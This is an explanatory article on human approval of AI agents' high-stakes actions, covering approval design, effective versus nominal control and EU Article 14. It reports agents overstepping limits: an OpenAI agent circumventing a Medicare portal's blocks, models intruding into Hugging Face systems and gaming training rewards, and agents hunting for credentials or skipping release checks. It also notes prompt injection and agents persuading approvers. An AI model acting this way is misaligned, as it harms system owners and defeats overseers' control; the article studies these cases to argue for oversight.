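# Human oversight of AI agents before high-stakes decisions

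## What AI agents are and what keeping control of them means

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to carry out a task. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent filing travel expenses reads the receipts, fills in the forms and submits them. Human oversight of agents means that people monitor this work, correct it, and make the final decision on the most important steps. It has become a separate subject because an agent's mistakes are actions. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's payment to the wrong account has often gone through before anyone sees it.

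Each action that an agent takes through software (running a command, sending an email, making a payment) is a tool call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes how these calls work. The model receives a list of available tools and, to use one, writes a message addressed to it. The tool runs, its response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. Before a tool runs, the request is only text, so software can still hold it back and ask a person to decide.

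OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have side effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. A high-stakes action is one whose failure would cause large or irreversible harm, and it may look just like a trivial one. For example, the same delete command can remove a scratch file or the only copy of a contract.

Systems can be agents to different degrees. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and the language models of the day in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper. They measured "agenticness" by the complexity of a system's goals and surroundings, how well it adapts, and how far it can work with little human supervision. The last component makes oversight difficult, because by this measure every added check makes a system somewhat less of an agent.

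### One task through the cycle

Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, then repeats these steps until the task is done or it needs a person's input. In the post's example, a user asks Claude Cowork, a product in which Anthropic's model Claude works as an agent, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense, submit it through the company's system) and works through them in order. The company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap.

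The failed submission is an observation, and it shows a gap in the plan. The agent has no figure for the cap or details of any other rules that apply, so it may stop and ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. If the user agrees, the agent uses the policy to revise its plan and the loop continues.

In Anthropic's story, the user is asked whether the agent may read a document, which is a minor decision. The agent had already taken a more consequential step without asking when it filed a claim with an employer in the user's name. Whether it would have asked first depends on how someone had set it up.

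Anthropic divides that set-up into four parts and treats each as both a source of capability and a possible point of oversight. The first is the model itself, whose training shapes what it knows and how it tends to behave. The second is the harness, the software and instructions that pass on, limit or hold the model's tool calls. In the expense task, the harness might tell the agent to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim until the user confirms it. The third is the tools, the services the agent can use. Without access to the expense system, the agent can read a receipt but cannot file it. The fourth is the environment, which covers where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent on a corporate laptop inside the company network can reach different data, with different stakes, than the same agent on a personal phone.

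These four places offer different kinds of control. Training changes what a model is likely to do, but Shavit and colleagues noted that a developer cannot guarantee a model's behaviour to downstream businesses and users. Taking away a tool limits what an agent can do, so an agent with no connection to the payment system cannot pay anyone through it, however badly the model reasons. Permissions that people set action by action fall between these two. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set an action to be always allowed, allowed only with approval, or blocked. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but make it ask before it sends an invitation.

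A weakness in one part of the system can also undermine safeguards in another. Anthropic says that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. They usually do this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's last ten messages. Describing an agent as a single loop is also now a simplification, because agents increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents, which run their own loops in parallel. Anthropic concedes that such work no longer appears to the user as one thread of actions.

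### Independence, and control over the means

Anthropic had published the principle behind these arrangements in August 2025, in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. The framework says that agents are valuable precisely because they can work independently, but that "humans should retain control over how their goals are pursued", particularly before high-stakes decisions. The word "how" matters because the user has chosen the goal but has not yet seen how the agent will pursue it, and an agent can pursue a harmless goal in damaging ways.

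In the framework's example about control, an agent that helps manage expenses finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company "would likely want a human to give approval" before the agent cancels subscriptions or downgrades service tiers. The framework does not define a high-stakes decision, and it isn't obvious that cancelling a subscription is one. Some subscriptions can be restored in an hour, but cancelling others may delete a department's stored data.

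In the second example, somebody asks an agent to "reduce customer churn" (the rate at which customers leave), and the agent starts to contact the facilities team about office layouts. This looks like a malfunction until the agent explains that customers whose sales representatives sit in the noisy open-plan area leave at a 40% higher rate, so it is requesting noise assessments and proposing desk moves. The explanation also lets the person check the agent's reasoning. A manager might know that the newest staff all sit in that area, in which case moving desks would do little for the customers.

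People can check an agent's work by reading its trace, the record of its plan, actions, results and commentary. Anthropic says it has not settled how much of the trace to show. People can't tell whether the agent is on track if they see too little detail, but too much overwhelms them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, applies the principle by default. According to the framework, it may read and analyse files in its directory without asking but must get approval before changing code or systems. Users can grant standing permission for routine tasks they trust it with. When Anthropic restated the principle in April 2026, it wrote that people need to keep "meaningful control" over how agents work, but the sentence no longer mentioned high-stakes decisions. Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests on tasks with dozens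 of actions, and it presents approval of a whole plan as the remedy. The company therefore expects people to exercise judgment at least partly on the overall strategy instead of on each action.

Other developers have said much the same. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues wrote that some decisions may be too important to delegate if there is "even a small chance" of error, and gave a large, irreversible financial transaction as an example. In another example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. They do not blame the user alone, because the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the business that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the airline could have required a human buyer's consent.

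*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) is more specific about which actions should wait. It calls for explicit human confirmation of actions "deemed critical or irreversible", and names deleting large amounts of data, making significant financial transactions and changing security settings. So three large developers, all of which sell agents, agree on the principle. Their agreement is evidence of what they intend, but not of whether the people who confirm actions catch problems.

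### In the loop and on the loop

Nearly all writing on the subject uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, the action waits until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. People use both phrases loosely, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them more precisely by what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the system produces its output anyway, and the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch".

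The test shows how much two similar-looking designs can differ. At one level of an older scale of automation, which Baum and Laux discuss, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next level up, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the user goes to lunch in the middle of the task, an agent with the first design waits for approval, while one with the second acts when the time runs out.

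An approval prompt is the simplest gate, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. In plan approval, a person reviews the agent's whole intended course of action before it starts. This gates only the start, and the person is on the loop for the rest. In Anthropic's version, the user can edit the plan before the agent starts and step in later. The two reviews catch different errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the values the agent later passes to a tool. For example, "Submit the hotel receipt" is a reasonable step to approve, but the plan would not show that the agent later enters $1,840 instead of $184.

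The labels therefore apply to particular actions, not to whole products. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. People can influence the braking only by adjusting its thresholds beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. An agent's standing permissions are similar, because a user who sets "always allow" approves many later actions in advance without seeing them.

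*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In its comparison, control in the loop is the strongest and slowest, and turns into rubber-stamping as decisions increase. Control on the loop keeps the agent efficient but depends on the person's vigilance, which fades. A person over the loop can oversee many agents but learns of individual harms late. The paper recommends layering the three by stakes, and requiring individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

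### Nominal and effective control

None of these positions guarantees that a person decides anything. Baum and Laux describe a person who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without judgment. Nothing happens without the click, but a timer could do the same job, so the person's control is only nominal. To have effective control, a person needs the relevant information, time to judge it, the competence and authority to refuse, and the ability to stop the action before it takes effect. If any of these is missing, the others do not make up for it.

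*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar list from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In their account, the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The overseer needs only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know which action would avert it. In the subscriptions example, a prompt to approve cancelling fourteen services doesn't provide that knowledge unless it also shows which services they are, who still uses them and what would happen to the data. Shavit and colleagues called supplying such context the key challenge of approval.

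The 2023 paper also notes that a user with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly and so considers each one less. It left open whether a minimum review time would help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem has grown since, because agents now produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. To judge one request well, a user has to keep the goal, the plan, the earlier actions and the current state in mind at once. Overseers can also fail when they have plenty of time. Sterz and colleagues describe the overseer of a fleet of self-driving vehicles who fails through inattention because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

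The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the systems it classes as high-risk; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives December 2027 as the earliest date on which this applies. According to the German engineering association VDE, businesses that use such systems must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. A job title guarantees neither competence nor authority. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. On authority, Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system. Examples include a broken stop button and the chance to object in a workplace that routinely disregards the overseer's objections.

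Their condition about intentions has no counterpart in the other list, and it is awkward to apply to agents because the person who answers the approval prompt is usually the user, who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues centre their argument on this double role, in which the user pursues a goal through the agent while also being expected to inspect it sceptically. Baum and Laux see the same conflict and suggest that a second, independent person at another level of the organisation review patterns across many decisions. This is feasible in a bank, but not for somebody booking a holiday through an agent, who has no colleague to do the review.

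The last condition is that the agent asks before it takes an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control", so an alert that arrives two seconds after a transfer doesn't meet the condition. The order matters more than the length of the delay. Baum and Laux count a periodic review as real-time control with a delay, as long as nothing takes effect until the review is over. A payment batch held overnight for a signature therefore meets the condition.

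The deadline is later for actions that stay reversible for a while. The buyer of the plane ticket would have kept effective control if they had received and read an ordinary purchase notice while they could still get a refund. Shavit and colleagues therefore concluded that the actions people review only afterwards should be the ones that are easier to reverse.

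## Reasons for a human decision before consequential actions, and the objections

Waiting for a person slows the agent and interrupts the person, so it needs a justification. The four main justifications support different arrangements, though they are easy to confuse because they all seem to conclude that a person should decide. If agents misread requests, the natural remedy is to ask the user. If some harm is permanent, a check has to come beforehand, but a machine might do the checking. If someone must answer for a decision, there has to be a responsible person or company, who may not be the one using the agent. The fourth justification, that developers cannot yet verify an agent's values, would no longer apply if they learned how.

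### Agents misjudge what the user wants

The most everyday argument has three premises:

1. Agents sometimes take actions that their user would have refused.
2. The user knows what they wanted, and can recognise such an action if they see it before it runs.
3. Answering the agent's question costs the user less than the mistakes would.

Therefore agents should ask the user before they take consequential actions.

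Cases of agents overstepping are well documented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post that draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but does more than the user has authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tests every model for this and says it does not currently see it in practice.

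In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, stored on the programmer's machine, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster of machines. The agent picked the job on the cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

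Anthropic does not say whether these users saw Claude Code's default approval prompt or had turned prompts off. A prompt would probably have saved the job, because its owner knows its name and only has to compare it with the one in the prompt. The branches are harder to protect this way, because if the prompt shows only a command with a pattern in it, the user has to work out which branches match and notice that they are on the server. Employees did refuse some of the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions for a test set, but that does not show that refusals are common.

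How much it helps to ask the user for approval also depends on why the agent is about to do something harmful. Asking helps most when the agent is overeager, because the doubt is then about what the user authorised. When the agent has made an honest mistake, asking helps only if the user knows something the agent doesn't. If both believe that the live database is a test copy, the user will approve the deletion and the data will be lost. In a prompt injection attack, the user can at least notice that they never asked for an email to a stranger, provided the approval request shows the recipient.

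In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, agents had to find a way into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. Nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet, which the institute names as a possible contributing cause. The model acted without authorization, and no approval step stopped it. If the agents had needed approval before first contacting an outside service, a person would have been asked to decide what the instructions had left open.

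Critics reply that a person may judge worse than the machine. Whether they are right depends on the judgment, because an approval prompt requires the user to decide both what the command will do and whether they want it done. A tired user reading a long chain of shell commands may well do worse than software at the first, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its prompts. On the second, Anthropic's experience with its automated reviewer, a separate AI system that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, favours the user. In most of the reviewer's misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The user's approval also authorises the action,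 which software's prediction of that approval cannot do.

Approval also has to come from the right person. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked for them. Anthropic later added better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The second agent provided some oversight, but it wasn't human. An approval prompt in the chat would have gone to the customer who wanted the discount. The shop's owner would presumably have refused to give away the PlayStation, but wouldn't want to approve every drink sale, and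 a spending limit would have worked as well for losses this small.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Some actions do harm that nobody can undo, so they have to be checked beforehand rather than reviewed afterward. This argument is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a human has to do the checking, since a software rule that blocks every deletion also acts beforehand.

Whether an action can be undone also depends partly on engineering. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may edit files inside the project without review, since the programmer can inspect those edits later through version control, which keeps the earlier versions. If a business keeps good backups, its agents have much less reason to ask before deleting something. But nobody can undo a disclosure once an outsider has read the file.

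On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, this happened during a training exercise in which OpenAI's models practised researching public spending and health statistics in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read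 it back.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data. The harm was therefore small, but an agent that can write a file to a government server could have done much worse.

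There is no sign that a person was approving the agent's actions. It was an internal agent without the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. The company documented the intrusion only after a retrospective review, by 12 August, but anyone who had knowingly approved the commands would have known about them in June. An approval step could have prevented the access, even if the approver did not understand the exploit. They would only have needed to know that the server had refused and that the agent now proposed to run its own instructions on it.

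There were too many runs for a person to check each one. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of them, and at one minute each, a single billion would take one person about 1,900 years of nonstop work. The prompt would have had to appear only at rare moments, such as when a site refuses access and the agent tries again. But a developer who can detect that moment can also have the software end the attempt automatically. The Medicare case is therefore good evidence for a check before the action, but weaker evidence that a human should do the checking.

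Anthropic's log contains smaller versions of the same behaviour. After an authentication error, one agent started searching configuration files for other credentials. When a check before a software release failed, another agent reran the command with an option that skips the check. Both agents treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around, and an agent could treat a human approver's refusal the same way. The approval step protects people only if a refusal also prevents the agent from reaching the same result by other means.

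Waiting for a human decision can also do harm, and Australia's response to the breach illustrates how long human handling can take. OpenAI's notification reached an inbox for public tip-offs early on Thursday 10 September. The agency's security team found it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, after the weekend. In the meantime, anyone else who had found the same flaw could have tried to exploit it. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He gave that figure at a press conference, and it may be rough. Even if the true figure were 50 hours, a defensive agent that found a flaw at 5 pm on Friday and waited until 9 am on Monday for approval would be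 too late.

The objection is right that waiting is not always the safe choice, but that doesn't mean the agent should do whatever it judges best. Taking a statistics portal offline for a weekend inconveniences some researchers, and a person can restore it on Monday, so an agent could reasonably do that and report it. Wiping the server to remove an intruder's files should wait for a person's decision, because it may be impossible to undo. Where both a delay and a mistaken action would do permanent harm, people can decide only in advance, as they do when they set the thresholds for a car's emergency braking.

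### Somebody to answer for the decision

Whoever makes a consequential decision must have the authority to make it and be accountable to others for it. Courts cannot fine an AI agent and employers cannot discipline it, so a person must make the decision.

The premises alone do not justify an approval step. They establish that some person or company must answer for the result, but companies already answer for many acts of employees that no manager individually approved. To justify an approval step, the argument needs a further premise, that it is fair to hold people responsible only for particular decisions in which they had a say. This is plausible for blaming an individual, but much less plausible for a company's duty to pay for damage.

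The Medicare case shows how unclear responsibility can be when no person chose the harmful act. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law and that observers do not expect OpenAI to face consequences. The law seems less settled than that. According to the same report, the federal police said they opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is not a finding that the access was lawful. Burke wants to rule out the defence that somebody "did not know the computer was loaded". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised intrusion into computers.

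On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. According to Stanciuc, a new regulator will be able to impose large fines, and developers will have to build security into every stage of making a model, report serious incidents quickly, let outside experts test their systems and publish their safety plans. Some of the recommendations are worded more cautiously. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and notes that the government did not release the review's findings. Officials will also examine a "failure to prevent" offence. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised before members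 of parliament in October and described new internal measures.

These duties all fall on the developer and concern security, testing and reporting, not the approval of individual actions. A failure-to-prevent offence could make a company liable for an agent's intrusion whether or not an employee had clicked "allow". Australia is therefore pursuing accountability mostly without the approval step that the argument is meant to justify.

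A serious objection to using approval to identify the responsible party is that a formal sign-off can shift blame to someone who had no real control. Suppose a bank clerk confirms two hundred payments a day that an agent has prepared, and one goes to a fraudster. The record shows the clerk's name, but not that the bank set the quota or that the screen left out the fact that the payee's account was a day old. The clerk had only what Baum and Laux call nominal control but now faces a penalty, while the bank's responsibility is hidden.

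The remedy is to assign responsibility according to control, so that approvers answer for what they could see and refuse, and the business answers for how it designed the approval step. A failure-to-prevent offence might help, because it would apply to the company. It might also tempt companies to add sign-offs as proof that they had tried to prevent the harm, so a regulator would have to check whether the approvers could do their job.

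### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while the systems are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the business that will deploy it.

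The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
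- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Most of this describes a person on the loop. The article requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even there, it allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

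The power to "disregard, override or reverse" may imply that a person must review some agents' actions before they happen. A recruiter can ignore a system's ranking of job applicants, but once an agent has also sent the rejections, it is too late to ignore the ranking, and an applicant may have taken another job before anyone reverses the decision. A provider could reasonably conclude that such an agent has to hold the emails until a person has checked them. This is an inference from the article's wording. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. A draft technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is meant to provide more detail.

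Many agents fall outside the article. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen CVs as high-risk, along with accounting agents that assess people's creditworthiness and customer-service agents that take part in credit or insurance decisions. For agents that write and deploy code, they list transparency rules and possibly product-security rules, but no high-risk classification.

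The Act therefore classifies systems mainly by where people use them and whose rights they affect, while the arguments above depend on what a particular action would do. Article 14 may not apply to a coding agent that can delete a company's only copy of its customer records. An agent that looks up medical spending also does not obviously fit any of the eight areas, so the article would probably not have applied to an agent like OpenAI's even if it had broken into a European portal.

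Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026. Until December 2027, an employer whose agent screens job applicants has no duty under Article 14, although EU data-protection law already restricts decisions that software alone makes about people.

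Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people, and they doubt that the dates are the main problem. The article does require providers to match oversight to a system's autonomy, but it gives no method for calculating how much oversight a more autonomous system needs.

### Values that developers cannot yet verify

Developers can test how an agent behaves, but they cannot yet verify what it will pursue in situations the tests did not cover. If its values are wrong, one unchecked action could do permanent harm. Until developers can verify those values, a person should make the final decision on any action that could do such harm.

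OpenAI's own findings support the claim about verification. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says the models, running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third-party systems. It calls these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Misalignment in Anthropic's sense involves a goal of the agent's own, so an agent that breaks into an outside system to do well on its assigned test could equally count as overeager.

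Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. That possibility is more troubling than the label. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that had to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward for completing the task. Because training may strengthen dispositions a developer does not want, Anthropic's statement that it does not see misaligned models in practice should be read as a description of its test results, which do not verify that its models are aligned.

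Approval prompts might not have stopped the July intrusion. OpenAI's account describes agents getting past technical limits without a person deciding on each step. A person reviewing the first attempt to exploit the infrastructure could have stopped it. But after that, agents able to take over shared infrastructure might also have been able to interfere with the software that issues the prompts.

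One objection is that nobody verifies the values of human employees either. Companies give new staff limited access and extend it as they prove reliable, and they could do the same with agents. This is largely right, and a user who grants standing permission for routine tasks already does this. But a track record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an employee. Further training can change the model behind a familiar product name. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a fault that appears once in a million tasks would appear about once a day if the model carries out a million tasks a day. A good record on small tasks is also little evidence of how the agent will act when it first has access to something valuable.

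A more serious problem is that human approval offers the least protection when the agent's values are worst, because a misaligned agent could write a reassuring explanation for the person who has to approve its action. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its automated reviewer sees so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A human approver often reads that prose and may be just as open to persuasion. When an agent's values are unverified, it is therefore better to restrict what the agent can access than to rely on an approval prompt. Where a person does decide, they need to see the command, its target and its likely effects separately from the agent's argument for it.

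## Which actions wait for approval and how the wait is enforced

Somebody has to decide in advance which of an agent's actions run immediately and which wait for a person's approval. An agent that asked about every step would leave its user doing much of the work, while one that never asked could do permanent damage before anybody looked. Software also has to enforce the decision, because an agent can forget or misread a rule.

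### What makes an action worth holding

Whether an action should wait for approval depends on how much harm it could do as well as whether it can be undone. Nobody can unsend an email, yet few users would want to approve "Thanks, the invoice has arrived." If an agent takes an online shop offline, a person can switch it back on with one click, but the shop has still lost a day's sales. The possible harm should be judged as if the action were wrong, since most of the payments an agent prepares will presumably be correct.

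Whether an action should wait also depends on its effects on other people and outside systems. If an agent garbles its user's private notes, the harm falls on the user, who can usually repair them. A customer who receives the wrong price list never agreed to deal with an agent, and the company can't control the customer's copy. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of agents in the EU to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They intend this for legal compliance, but a company needs the same list to sort actions by their stakes. Any action missing from the list should wait for approval by default.

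Whether an action is within scope depends on the user's request. Deleting a folder is fine if the user named that folder, but it is a serious overreach if the user asked for "a bit of tidying". OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. An agent can apply this by considering what would happen if its assumption were false. If "tidying" did not include deleting, the user would lose files, so the agent should ask.

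The last property is the agent's uncertainty. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an agent can look up a firm's payment terms, but it has to ask the owner whether they would rather pay late than borrow.

Software can check an amount, a recipient or the existence of a backup without relying on the model. It cannot check scope or uncertainty this way, because scope depends on what the user meant and an agent can be confident but wrong. A cautious design would use fixed rules about reversibility, size and the involvement of outsiders to decide which actions must always wait for approval. The agent could make other actions wait when it has doubts, but it could not waive a wait that the rules require.

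The rules also have to depend on the particular call, because the same tool can do both trivial and dangerous things. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mouse click carries little meaning by itself but can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to inspect, but it usually has more direct power over files, networks and running programs.

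### Ten actions in one office task

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to "sort out the overdue invoice from the printing firm". The firm has emailed to say that it is still waiting for $4,180 and that its bank details have changed. This is ordinary work for the finance agents that Nannini and colleagues describe, which extract data from invoices, compare it with purchase orders, route it for approval and trigger the payment. The agent's actions could fall into four tiers:

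| Action | Tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the firm's email and invoice | Read | Runs |
| 2. Look up the purchase order | Read | Runs |
| 3. Search the web for the firm's phone number | Read | Runs if the search contains no private data |
| 4. Write a reply without sending it | Draft | Runs |
| 5. Prepare the payment without releasing it | Draft | Runs |
| 6. Mark the invoice "under review" | Change reversibly | Runs, and the software keeps the old value |
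| 7. Move next week's call with the firm | Change reversibly (doubtful) | Waits, unless the user has allowed it in advance |
| 8. Replace the firm's bank details | Change reversibly (doubtful) | Waits |
| 9. Send the firm last year's payment records | Commit irreversibly | Waits |
| 10. Release the payment | Commit irreversibly | Waits |

Moving the call is a borderline case because the agent can move it back, but the calendar will already have emailed the other participants. The harm is small, so a user could reasonably allow it in advance.

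Changing the firm's bank details is a more serious case. The new account number came from an email that a fraudster could have written, and every payment to the firm will go to that account until someone restores the old number. Anyone can restore it because the accounting system keeps it, but that won't bring back payments already sent. The change should wait until a person has called the firm on a phone number already on file.

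Sending the payment records is a disclosure, so nobody can undo it once the firm has read them. The approver needs to see the file's contents, because "payments_2025.xlsx" might also list what the company pays the firm's competitors. Actions in the lower tiers can also disclose information. A web search sends its words to an outside company, so searching for the firm's name and the unpaid amount reveals a little about the company's finances. Even a draft discloses something if the agent saves it in a folder that many employees can open.

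Steps that look harmless one at a time can also add up to a harmful result. Changing the bank details moves no money, and paying a regular supplier the amount on its invoice looks routine. Together they could send $4,180 to a thief, and someone who approved only the payment would see a familiar name and the right amount. If payments over $500 need approval, an agent could also avoid the rule by paying the invoice in nine instalments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how software authorises agents' actions and names limits on accumulated actions as one of two main unresolved gaps. For money, a running total per payee solves much of the problem. It is harder to see what to count for information, since three innocuous documents can together reveal a planned redundancy.

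### Where developers and governments draw the line

Developers' published rules are simpler than this. OpenAI lets organisations build workspace agents, which work with the organisation's files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, any action that can write needs human approval by default, and the agent's author can change that setting. Software can easily tell which actions can write. In the invoice task, the default setting would hold the trivial "under review" mark as well as the payment, but would presumably let the web search through.

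OpenAI used a different criterion in July 2025, when its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that the agent would request permission before "actions of consequence". That criterion is closer to what users care about, but something has to judge which actions are consequential. If the model does, it skips the prompt when it underestimates an action's consequences. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs people with longer tasks to ChatGPT Work.

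Anthropic's permission settings leave more of the choice to the user. This suits people who know their own risks. But a user who allowed the agent to "edit supplier records" in March, when it was correcting postcodes, has also allowed it to change bank details in June. Someone who builds a workspace agent has a similar problem, because they make these choices for colleagues whose work they may not know well.

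An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus on research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the large developers. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the last of which is human oversight. This principle is based on the premise that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls for people to make structured decisions at defined points instead, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval before the action is one accepted form of oversight, alongside live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

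Under the principle, developers build the means for an agent to pause and request a decision. The organisations that deploy agents choose which kind of oversight suits their setting, and can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The principle gives no figure for how reliable an agent must be. A good record of marking invoices would be weak evidence that the agent should release payments.

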